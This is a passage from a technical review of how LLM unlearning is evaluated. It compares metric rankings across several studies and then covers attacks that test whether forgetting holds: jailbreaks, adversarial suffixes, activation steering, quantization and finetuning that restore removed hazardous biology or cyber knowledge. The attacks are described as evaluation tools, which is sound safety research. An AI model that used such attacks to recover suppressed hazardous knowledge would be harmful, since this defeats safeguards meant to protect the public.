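The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, where robustness is the harmonic mean of the quantization and relearning scores. Extraction strength scores 0.95 for quantization and 0.68 for relearning, which gives a robustness of 0.79. With its faithfulness of 0.92, its overall score is 0.85. One reason for combining faithfulness and robustness this way is that a useless metric can be perfectly robust. For example, a metric that returned the same number for every model would never change under quantization.

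Several metrics in the table are variants of metrics whose formulas appear above. Paraphrased probability and paraphrased ROUGE use a reworded version of the correct answer. Jailbreak ROUGE starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" and scores what follows. Among the membership inference (MIA) metrics, LOSS uses the model's loss, and ZLib divides the loss by the text's compressed length. Min-K++ is Min-K with each token's log-probability standardized against the model's predictions for all possible tokens at that position.

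| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Robustness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
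| MIA, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| MIA, Min-K | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MIA, LOSS | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MIA, Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength ranks first overall, although it leads only on the quantization test. Truth ratio is the most faithful metric, meaning that it separates the pools best, but it does badly under relearning because checkpoints it classifies as unlearned tend to regain the facts much faster than the retain model learns them. Three of the four membership inference metrics are almost as faithful as truth ratio but are among the weakest under quantization. Paraphrased probability has the best relearning score and the worst faithfulness.

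The faithfulness results make sense given how the pools differ. A model trained on wrong answers in TOFU's style will give a fairly high probability to any answer in that style, including the correct one. Answer probability and ROUGE can therefore be high even when the model doesn't know the answer. Truth ratio divides by the probability of similar wrong answers, which should cancel most of the effect of style.

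The order of the top five or six metrics on faithfulness is uncertain because the gaps between them are small. An AUC of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04 even if the 60 models were independent, and they aren't, since each pool contains only three datasets. The gap between truth ratio (0.95) and paraphrased probability (0.71), however, is large enough to take seriously.

These figures come from the June 2025 preprint. Dorna and colleagues published a version at NeurIPS later that year, which kept the meta-evaluation and expanded the library from 9 unlearning algorithms to 13. In their conference slides, they report the same main results, that extraction strength is best overall and membership inference is faithful but the least robust, and add that "no metric is truly faithful or robust".

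Dorna and colleagues also used this ranking of metrics when they compared unlearning methods. They built their memorization score from the top four metrics in this table: extraction strength, exact memorization, truth ratio and paraphrased probability. If the ranking is unstable, the reason for choosing these four is weaker.

### Penalizing change in both directions

Lee, Kim and Jo reran the tests in May 2026 on the same benchmark and base model, with pools of the same size. Their objection to the quantization score is that it penalizes only a rise. Quantization can damage a model's ability to write fluent text, and then ROUGE falls whether or not the model has lost any knowledge. A metric that falls for this reason is unstable, but the original formula gives it full marks. Their symmetric versions penalize movement either way. Both rest on one measure of how close two numbers are, which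 equals 1 when they match:

$$g(a, b) = 1 - \frac{|a - b|}{|a| + |b|}$$

The quantization score is $Q = g(m, m')$, and the relearning score is $R = g(\Delta_{\text{ret}}, \Delta_{\text{unl}})$.

A metric that falls from 0.10 to 0.05 now gets a quantization score of 0.67, the same as one that rises from 0.05 to 0.10. For relearning, a model that recovers less than the retain model also loses points.

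They scored 20 metrics on 150 checkpoints from the same eight methods. They added four "normalized" membership inference scores and four metrics computed from the model's internals to the original 12. The normalized scores measure distance from the retain model's AUC, much as PrivLeak does. One of the internal metrics is their own Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which estimates how much forget-set knowledge is recoverable from a model's activations. The other three are logit lens, which reads the activations through the original model's output layer; CKA, which compares the activations' overall geometry with the retain model's; and the Fisher score, which compares how sensitive the weights are to the forget set.

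| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Robustness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Logit lens | 0.902 | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Extraction strength | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Normalized ZLib | 0.790 | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.704 | 0.745 |
| Answer probability | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.757 | 0.924 | 0.642 |
| Normalized Min-K | 0.786 | 0.891 | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.697 |
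| Exact memorization | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.984 | 0.605 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.899 |
| Normalized LOSS | 0.778 | 0.891 | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.663 |
| MIA, Min-K | 0.774 | 0.907 | 0.675 | 0.923 | 0.532 |
| MIA, LOSS | 0.767 | 0.902 | 0.668 | 0.935 | 0.519 |
| MIA, ZLib | 0.737 | 0.867 | 0.641 | 0.938 | 0.487 |
| Fisher | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
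| Normalized Min-K++ | 0.686 | 0.799 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 0.566 |
| MIA, Min-K++ | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.579 | 0.883 | 0.431 |
| Truth ratio | 0.542 | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| ROUGE | 0.456 | 0.722 | 0.333 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.438 | 0.757 | 0.308 | 0.971 | 0.183 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.209 | 0.832 | 0.119 | 0.951 | 0.064 |
| CKA | 0.051 | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

Truth ratio drops from 0.73 to 0.54 and paraphrased ROUGE from 0.72 to 0.21, while most membership inference metrics improve. Extraction strength is still the best of the original 12 metrics, although UDS and logit lens now score higher.

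UDS has some advantage in this test because it uses the retain model as its reference, and the models in the negative pool, like the retain model, were never trained on the facts. This should help with faithfulness, but it can't be sufficient, since CKA uses the same reference and separates the pools worse than any other metric in the table.

The harmonic mean exaggerates some of the falls in score. Paraphrased ROUGE scores 0.832 for faithfulness and 0.951 for quantization, but its relearning score of 0.064 lowers its overall score to 0.21. With arithmetic means at both steps, it would score 0.67 and truth ratio would score 0.78.

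### How far the two text studies agree

The next table ranks the 12 shared metrics by overall score in each study and works out Spearman's rho.

| Metric | Dorna: score | Dorna: rank | Lee, Kim and Jo: score | Lee, Kim and Jo: rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 2 | 0.782 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 3.5 | 0.542 | 9 | 30.25 |
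| Paraphrased probability | 0.73 | 3.5 | 0.782 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.72 | 5.5 | 0.209 | 12 | 42.25 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 5.5 | 0.786 | 2 | 12.25 |
| MIA, ZLib | 0.71 | 7 | 0.737 | 7 | 0 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 8 | 0.456 | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.69 | 9 | 0.438 | 11 | 4 |
| MIA, Min-K | 0.67 | 10 | 0.774 | 5 | 25 |
| MIA, LOSS | 0.66 | 11 | 0.767 | 6 | 25 |
| MIA, Min-K++ | 0.61 | 12 | 0.677 | 8 | 16 |

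The squared differences add up to 161, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 161}{12 \times 143} = 0.44$$

or 0.43 once corrected for ties. Of the 66 pairs of metrics, 42 keep their order, 21 reverse and three are tied in one of the studies. With 12 items, rho has to reach about 0.59 to pass the 5% threshold, so 0.43 is compatible with chance. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.8. Even 0.43 depends on the aggregation rule: with ordinary averages in place of harmonic means in both studies, the correlation falls to 0.09.

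The agreement is much better on some parts of the test than on others:

| Part of the test | Rank correlation between the studies |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.97 |
| Relearning | 0.85 |
| Quantization | 0.51 |
| Robustness (both combined) | 0.47 |
| Overall | 0.43 |

Combined robustness agrees less between the original study and the repeat than either of its parts does. It is a harmonic mean, so it depends mostly on a metric's weaker part. In the original study, the weaker part was quantization for some metrics (such as membership inference on the loss, at 0.48) and relearning for others (such as truth ratio, at 0.43). In the repeat, all 12 metrics score at least 0.85 on quantization, so they rank exactly the same on combined robustness as on relearning.

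The overall rankings disagree mainly because the relearning scores spread out in the repeat. Replacing only the original relearning scores with those from the repeat raises the correlation between the rankings from 0.43 to 0.96. Replacing only the quantization scores raises it to 0.77, and replacing only the faithfulness scores raises it to 0.49. The order of the relearning scores changed little, but paraphrased ROUGE fell from 0.45 to 0.06, while Min-K fell only from 0.57 to 0.53.

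### The formula or the checkpoints

It would be natural to blame the new formula for all of this, but some algebra suggests that the checkpoints matter at least as much. Let $s$ be the smaller of the scores before and after quantization, divided by the larger. The symmetric score then simplifies to

$$Q = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

When a metric rises after quantization, the symmetric formula gives a higher score than the one-sided formula (0.67 against 0.50 if the metric doubles). When a metric falls, the one-sided score is 1 and the symmetric score is lower. Switching from the one-sided to the symmetric formula can therefore raise a checkpoint's score from $s$ to at most $2s/(1+s)$. Because this function is concave, the same bound applies to scores averaged over checkpoints.

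Membership inference on the loss averaged 0.48 under quantization in the original study, while Lee, Kim and Jo report 0.935. On the same checkpoints, the symmetric formula could raise the original average to no more than 0.65, so something else must have changed, most likely the learning rate. Dorna and colleagues quantized only checkpoints unlearned at $10^{-5}$, where quantization revives the most knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo mention no such restriction, and only 50 of their 150 checkpoints used that rate. Membership inference may therefore appear fragile under quantization mostly because the original study tested gently unlearned models.

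The relearning results are harder to explain by the change of formula alone. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute ROUGE's low scores to unlearned models regaining far more than the retain model learns in one epoch. The old, one-sided formula already penalizes that case, and more heavily than the symmetric one does. If their explanation is right, truth ratio and the ROUGE metrics would have scored at least as badly on the new checkpoints under the old formula. The change of formula could explain the fall in scores only if many checkpoints recovered less than the retain model or moved in the opposite direction.

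The implementations seem to differ in other ways too. Faithfulness has the same definition in both studies, but exact memorization scores 0.90 in one and 0.82 in the other. Scoring a single set of checkpoints with both formulas would show how much each change contributed. Dorna and colleagues have released their checkpoints, and Lee, Kim and Jo have posted scores for all 150 of theirs, so this would take little new work.

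Several results hold in both studies. Extraction strength is the best of the 12 metrics overall. Truth ratio is the most faithful but does poorly under relearning, while paraphrased probability is the least faithful but does best under relearning. Min-K++ is the weakest of the four membership inference metrics. The studies disagree about the middle of the ranking, particularly whether truth ratio and the ROUGE metrics are more reliable than membership inference. In the repeat, answer probability replaces truth ratio in the top four.

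### Image-and-text models

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) applied the tests to models that answer questions about images. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark built around profiles and pictures of invented people, again with a 10% forget set. The pools follow the same plan as before, with six datasets and five learning rates. For the positive pool, GPT-4o paraphrased the questions and expanded the answers.

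Seven of the 13 metrics in this October 2026 study also appear in the text studies. Among the other six, BLEU measures overlap in short runs of words, cloze measures accuracy at filling in blanks, and classification measures accuracy at choosing among listed answers. The KS test and JS distance statistically compare the model's answers with those of a retain model. GradNorm is a membership inference metric based on the size of the loss gradient, which tends to be smaller for text the model has trained on.

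| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Robustness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.921 | 0.870 | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| Truth ratio | 0.896 | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| KS test | 0.888 | 0.991 | 0.804 | 0.900 | 0.727 |
| Answer probability | 0.887 | 0.924 | 0.853 | 0.928 | 0.789 |
| MIA, GradNorm | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.892 |
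| MIA, LOSS | 0.817 | 0.813 | 0.821 | 0.988 | 0.703 |
| MIA, ZLib | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.763 | 0.985 | 0.623 |
| JS distance | 0.793 | 0.934 | 0.689 | 0.697 | 0.681 |
| Cloze | 0.766 | 0.626 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| MIA, Min-K | 0.755 | 0.816 | 0.703 | 0.959 | 0.555 |
| Classification | 0.740 | 0.604 | 0.954 | 0.978 | 0.930 |
| MIA, Min-K++ | 0.493 | 0.586 | 0.426 | 0.753 | 0.297 |

The results in the table differ greatly from the text results. Truth ratio has the highest combined robustness of all 13 metrics, although it was one of the weakest under relearning in both text studies. ROUGE-L moves from the lower half to second place. Over the seven shared metrics, the overall ranking correlates at 0.64 with that of Dorna and colleagues and at −0.39 with that of Lee, Kim and Jo. Neither correlation reaches the 0.79 needed to rule out chance with seven items. Even faithfulness, which was stable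 between the text studies, has a correlation of −0.32 with the original.

Part of the difference comes from yet another quantization formula. Chen and colleagues first convert each score into an unlearning score, where higher means more forgetting (in effect $1 - m$), and then divide the value after quantization by the value before. For a metric that starts near zero, as a checkpoint classified as unlearned usually does, that makes a large relative change in knowledge look small:

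| Knowledge score before and after quantization | One-sided (Dorna) | Symmetric (Lee, Kim and Jo) | One-sided on $1 - m$ (Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 → 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Doubling the visible knowledge gives a score of 0.95 in the first row. BLEU is typically low to begin with, so its quantization score of 0.998 is weak evidence about whether knowledge came back. The quantization columns of the image study and the text studies are not comparable.

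The relearning score does not have this problem because it uses differences, in which the conversion cancels out: $(1 - m) - (1 - m') = m' - m$. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is the one Dorna and colleagues used. So the gap between truth ratio's relearning score of 0.99 and its 0.43 in the original text study must come from differences in the model, the data, the relearning schedule or how the teams computed truth ratio.

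The data may explain much of this, because the original model seems to have learned the facts only weakly. In the paper's separate comparison of unlearning methods on this benchmark, the original model filled in 13.5% of the blanks correctly on the forget set, while the retain model, which was not trained on those people, filled in 12.5%. On held-out questions about the same people, the retain model did slightly better than the original. ROUGE-L was 0.24 for the original model and 0.21 for the retain model. Only answer probability differed clearly, at 0.50 for the original model and 0.25 for the retain model.

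That would explain why cloze and classification barely separate the pools, with faithfulness of 0.63 and 0.60. The weak separation also makes their high robustness less impressive. If a metric's score differs little between a model that knows the facts and one that doesn't, it can change only a little when the knowledge returns. Cloze comes close to the constant metric, which never detects anything.

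ROUGE-L and BLEU separate the pools reasonably well, so their lead isn't just an artefact. But the evidence supports using them only on this benchmark and model, and the text studies give no reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not test extraction strength or exact memorization, the leading text metrics, so nobody has shown that these work on image-and-text models.

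### Partial forgetting, pretrained knowledge and model size

All three studies treat knowledge as present or absent. Every model in the positive pool trained on all of the target facts, and every model in the negative pool trained on none. Ranking unlearning methods is harder because it requires correctly ordering checkpoints that have lost, for example, 30%, 60% and 90% of the knowledge. A metric with a faithfulness of 1 could still get that order wrong.

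Lee, Kim and Jo ran a check of this kind, but only for UDS. They tested models trained without 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set, and the 1B versions scored 0.002, 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. The scores closely track the share of the forget set left out. Running the same check on extraction strength, truth ratio and the other metrics would take few resources and would be more directly relevant to method rankings than the AUC is.

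The pools also contain no over-unlearned models, which the less-is-better rule and the closeness rule would judge differently. The faithfulness test checks whether a metric gives lower scores to models without the knowledge, but not how it scores a model pushed well below the retain model. The utility filter then removes many of the most damaged checkpoints from the robustness tests. UDS cannot detect over-unlearning even in principle, because it caps its score at the retain model's level.

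Membership inference may also need a different test. These studies score it as a detector of facts, but it is meant to detect whether particular text was in the training data. A model that learned the facts from a rewritten biography knows them without having seen the original question-answer pairs. Dorna and colleagues accept that faithfulness and robustness are minimal requirements that may not cover everything a good metric needs.

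The design depends on invented facts, which the models learned in a few epochs of finetuning on a small set of texts in a uniform style. Models learn hazardous knowledge of the kind WMDP targets during pretraining, from many documents that word the same fact differently. Metrics that compare a model's output with one fixed answer, such as extraction strength, might do worse on that knowledge, but these pools can't be used to test whether they do.

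The text results also come from a single 1B model. Lee, Kim and Jo repeated their partial-knowledge check at 3B and 8B. UDS ranked the models in the same order at both sizes, though the partly trained models scored somewhat lower at 8B. They did not repeat the comparison of 20 metrics at those sizes. The evidence for ranking extraction strength first therefore comes from two studies that share a benchmark, base model and pool design.

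## Testing whether a metric's verdict survives attack

An unlearned model may score low because the knowledge is gone, or because the model no longer reveals it when asked directly. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by scoring a set of checkpoints, applying the same attack to each, and scoring them again to see whether the ranking changes. This test doesn't require a retain model or models with known training data, so it also works for knowledge learned in pretraining.

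The attacks fall into three classes. Prompt attacks change only the input. For example, they may use wording that gets around refusals (a jailbreak), translate the question, or put a few worked examples before it. Activation attacks read or alter the model's internal state while it runs. Weight attacks change the model's weights through further training, pruning (deleting some weights) or quantization. Anyone who can use a model can try a prompt attack, but the other two classes usually require a copy of the model.

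### Early cases of reversed verdicts

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, proposed eight tests that later work drew on: questions in other languages, jailbreak prompts, relearning from material in the prompt, relearning through finetuning, downstream tasks, latent knowledge in the activations, comparison with a simple prompting baseline, and side effects on similar subjects. They also criticized Familiarity, the score Eldan and Russinovich had used for their method of unlearning Harry Potter, because it may favour that method.

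*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and an older method, LLMU. Simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. That rise multiplies the score by 18.5, so the starting accuracy was at most 5.4%. If the test had four options, like WMDP, that is far below the 25% expected from guessing. In that case, the model was probably failing to produce usable answers, and its low score was weak evidence of what it knew. Further training on harmless data also brought the knowledge back.

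Quantization can reverse a metric's verdict without any attacker, since people routinely quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantizing unlearned models brought retention of the supposedly forgotten knowledge back up to about 89%. According to Dorna and colleagues, PrivLeak indicated successful unlearning at full precision but failed unlearning after quantization.

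PrivLeak's result for the full-precision model may still have been correct, since membership inference could have failed on that model and succeeded on the quantized one. But the reversal matters for rankings, because rounding probably undoes the most unlearning for methods that change the weights least. A ranking made at full precision may therefore not apply to the quantized models that people run.

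### Correlating scores before and after an attack

Wang and colleagues used such cases to test five metrics: extraction strength, exact memorization, ROUGE-L, perplexity, and the divergence between the unlearned and original models' predictions. They unlearned TOFU authors from two models (Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B) with four methods and three forget-set sizes, for 24 combinations. They consider a metric good if its scores before and after an attack have a high Pearson (linear) correlation.

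The attacks were jailbreaks, relearning, probing (decoding answers from the model's middle layers) and token noising (replacing 5% of the tokens in the target text). Relearning disturbed the scores most. Extraction strength was the most robust metric under relearning and probing, while ROUGE-L was the least robust under relearning, jailbreaks and noise. For perplexity on text outside the forget set, scores before and after probing were negatively correlated. Under jailbreaks and noise, extraction strength, exact memorization and perplexity had similar before-and-after correlations.

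The test relies on a distinction between a model's knowledge and its surface behaviour. If an attack changes behaviour but not knowledge, a metric that depends on knowledge should rank models in the same order before and after. Wang and colleagues accept that jailbreaks and probing are therefore better tests than relearning, which can add knowledge. By their reasoning, the case for extraction strength rests mainly on probing, because extraction strength has no clear lead under jailbreaks. Dorna and colleagues left out the probing test, which was uninformative because the probed models scored low on every metric.

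A high Pearson correlation also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Suppose four checkpoints score 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.80 before an attack and 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.85 after it. The three best checkpoints reverse their order and Kendall's tau is 0, but the Pearson correlation is 0.996 because the fourth checkpoint, which barely forgot anything, scores far above the others both times.

The objection from Dorna and colleagues that a useless metric can be perfectly stable applies to this test too. Suppose a metric returns 0 for every Phi-1.5 checkpoint and 1 for every Llama-2-7B checkpoint. Across the 24 combinations, its scores before and after any attack would correlate perfectly, even though it measures nothing about forgetting. Wang and colleagues pooled the two models because a changed score may come from the unlearning method instead of the metric, and they hoped that variety would average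 this out. But pooling also raises the correlation for any metric that picks up stable differences between models.

Extraction strength also came first in the study by Dorna and colleagues, which tests faithfulness as well. This result is stronger evidence for the metric than the correlations alone.

### Predicting attacks from a model's activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to predict an attack's success without running it. They took a model's activations for a question about a concept, such as Harry Potter, and subtracted its activations for the same question with the identifying name replaced. The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the concept, and scatter if it doesn't. The paper calls this scattering activation fragmentation.

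Across ten models, all nine metrics tested separated 96 Harry Potter questions from 100 TOFU questions. This is a weaker test than one using the pools that Dorna and colleagues built, because it compares two subjects within one model. A metric could pass by detecting a famous name or a difference in question style.

They then applied five unlearning methods to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the concepts to forget. Next, they ran four attacks: worked examples in the prompt, an adversarial suffix (an optimized string added to the question), activation steering (adding a vector to the model's internal state) and membership inference. To check whether any correlation depended on a single run, they left out one run at a time and recorded whether each correlation changed sign. The table covers eight fragmentation metrics and the 26 to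 27 runs that the paper counts as verified unlearning.

| Attack | Metrics whose correlation never changed sign | Metrics with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Activation steering | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Adversarial suffix | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Membership inference | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Only the in-context attack gave correlations that were both stable and significant. Four of the eight metrics are rescaled versions of the same quantity, so they are not separate confirmations. In the paper's comparison with earlier metrics, these four correlate equally strongly with each attack.

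Over a wider set of 44 to 45 runs, a few related metrics did correlate with the success of the suffix and steering attacks. More scatter went with more success for these two attacks, but with less success for the in-context attack. Scatter therefore can't give one general ranking of checkpoints by how recoverable their knowledge is.

Even the in-context result is weaker than it looks. The attack used 25 questions per run. In the 26 verified runs with published results, it changed the number of correct answers by between −1 and +2, and in half of them the number stayed the same. The choice of concept also explains much of the correlation. Recalculated from the published results, the correlation is 0.51 over all 44 runs, which matches the paper's figure for its measure of how well the differences align. It is only 0.18 within the 15 Shakespeare runs and 0.22 over the other 29, and neither is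 significant. Shakespeare runs tend to have both better-aligned activations and larger gains from the attack, which is enough to create a correlation between the two when all the runs are combined.

The paper's outcome measures also have problems. A run counts as verified if ROUGE-L on the forget set is below 0.10 and performance on the retain set stays above 80% of its original level. Five of the nine combinations of original model and concept already met the ROUGE-L condition before any unlearning. The suffix attack scored 0 on all nine original combinations but 1.0 on 20 of the 44 unlearned runs. Unless those zeros are placeholders, the attack's score doesn't simply rise with the amount of knowledge in the model.

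### Direct questions as a predictor of attacks

The next table also uses the published results from Peleg and colleagues to check how an ordinary score, forget-set ROUGE-L on direct questions, relates to attack success. It gives the score's rank correlation with success under three of the attacks. A positive value means that models that reveal more when asked directly also tend to reveal more under attack. For comparison, the second column gives the strongest correlation, ignoring sign, that the paper reports for any of its nine internal metrics.

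| Attack | Best internal metric | ROUGE-L, all 44 runs | ROUGE-L, without gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.51 | −0.08 | −0.29 |
| Adversarial suffix | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Activation steering | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

ROUGE-L predicted steering better than any internal metric and did about as well on the suffix attack. Much of its predictive power comes from nine gradient-ascent runs that score exactly 0 on ROUGE-L and give attackers almost nothing, probably because the models have stopped answering those questions sensibly. Without these runs, answers to direct questions are poor predictors of what an attack will recover. The internal metrics might also predict less well without them, so comparing the last column with the second isn't fair.

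*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B scored 27.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after SimNPO, close to guessing. A prompt attack that uses the model's gradients raised this to 38.7%, while two other attacks left it at 26.6%. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, one of those two attacks reached 31.8% and the gradient-based one 31.0%. That gap is within sampling error, but the gradient-based attack clearly had no advantage there. An evaluator who had tried only the other two attacks on SimNPO would have concluded that its low score was sound.

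### Whether success under one attack predicts success under another

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, their term for changes to activations or weights, and measured the rise in WMDP biology accuracy.

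Besides GradDiff and RMU, the methods were RMU+LAT (RMU with adversarial training), RepNoise (which pushes activations towards noise), ELM (which trains the model to imitate ignorance), RR (which redirects activations), PB&J (which uses projections of activations) and TAR (which trains the model to withstand later finetuning). The table shows the accuracy of each method's best checkpoint before attack and after the most successful attack of each kind. MT-Bench measures how well the model can still hold a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

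| Model | Direct questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |

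ELM looks best on direct questions and worst after tampering, when its accuracy returns to the original model's level. Across the eight methods, the ranking on direct questions has a rank correlation of 0.31 with the ranking after prompt attacks and −0.59 with the ranking after tampering. The two post-attack rankings correlate at −0.16. None of these correlations reaches the magnitude of 0.74 needed for statistical significance, so the negative values don't establish that the ranking reverses, but the results don't support using one ranking in place of another either. Excluding GradDiff and TAR, whose models could barely converse, changes the −0.59 correlation only to −0.53.

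Part of the problem is that the eight methods score close together on direct questions, between 24% and 32%. These scores are near the 25% expected from guessing, and some of the gaps between them are within sampling error. After tampering, the same methods score between 36% and 71%.

Individual attacks agree better across all 65 models. The success of any two prompt attacks correlates at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks correlate less, both with each other and with prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also found that three underlying components explain 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks, so the attacks have a lot in common but can't be reduced to one scale of robustness.

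The design may inflate some of this agreement. Early checkpoints have lost little knowledge, so no attack can raise their accuracy much, while every attack can recover more from later checkpoints. Two attacks' results could therefore correlate only because both depend on how far unlearning had gone. In the component analysis, Che and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight to checkpoints that had unlearned well without losing other abilities. They also caution that the 65 models are not independent.

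Tampering is more reliable as an upper estimate. The stronger of two finetuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and finetuning did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. But finetuning did not predict the size of prompt-attack gains well. Pruning and finetuning on unrelated text predicted it better, although they recover less. An evaluator might therefore use one attack to estimate the worst case and another to rank the models.

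Prediction also weakened when the researchers measured biology ability with the institute's own evaluation instead of WMDP. After they controlled for each model's WMDP score, only pruning and finetuning on unrelated text remained informative.

The choice of attack can reverse a comparison between families of methods, so a paper's claim that one family is "more robust" means little unless it names the attack. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that methods that push a model's outputs away from the forget set, such as NPO, generally better resist relearning on related data, while methods that disrupt internal activations, such as RMU, better resist finetuning on unrelated data.

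The choice of attack seems to matter more than the choice of scoring method. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares three ways of detecting leaked knowledge after relearning: keyword matching, similarity of meaning, and judgement by another language model. Their Pearson correlations all exceed 0.99. However, the comparison covers different relearning data and amounts of relearning, so the leakage probably varies widely, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. The correlations don't show that the three scores would rank similar methods identically.

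Rankings of the attacks are also uncertain. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers proposing new privacy attacks tend to use different experimental settings, which can favour one attack over the rest. An evaluator who picks the attack with the best published results may therefore miss the strongest one.

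### Attack success as a criterion or as another metric

Wang and colleagues consider a forgetting metric good if its ranking of unlearning methods stays the same under attack. But attacks do not all reveal the same hidden quantity. Given the results from Che and colleagues, a metric that perfectly predicted the ranking after finetuning would do badly when judged by prompt attacks. The choice of attack therefore partly determines which metric is judged best.

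Dorna and colleagues class prompt attacks as ordinary metrics because they take little computation and need no access to the weights. They reserve attacks that change the weights for testing metrics and for a final audit before release, since an outside auditor may not have the weights and further training takes computation. Lee, Kim and Jo likewise list jailbreak ROUGE among their output metrics. In both studies, it was slightly more faithful than plain ROUGE.

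Some recent work uses the attack result as the main score. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports extraction strength on TOFU averaged over the first three epochs of an attacker's training, and again after the fifth. For WMDP it reports accuracy at similar points. The defence is meant to stop people from training a forbidden capability into a released model, so a score taken before the attack would not show whether it works.

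The right test depends on the claim. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a model with hazardous knowledge removed, accuracy after tampering is close to the property that matters, so there is little reason to treat it only as a check on another metric. If the claim is that users of a hosted model cannot extract a person's data, prompt attacks are more relevant. Recovery through finetuning then matters only if the provider allows finetuning or the weights leak.

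An attack used as a metric has to measure knowledge the model already has. A failed attack proves little because a stronger one might succeed, and a successful attack may have taught the model something new. Che and colleagues have good evidence that their shortest attacks did not teach the knowledge. A single step of further training raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and one step is too little training to teach that much biology. Longer attacks could teach it, so they require a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge. Running the same tampering attacks on the 60 models that Dorna and colleagues built would show which attacks separate models trained on the knowledge from models that never had it, and which raise the scores of both.

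## Comparing scores with a model retrained without the data

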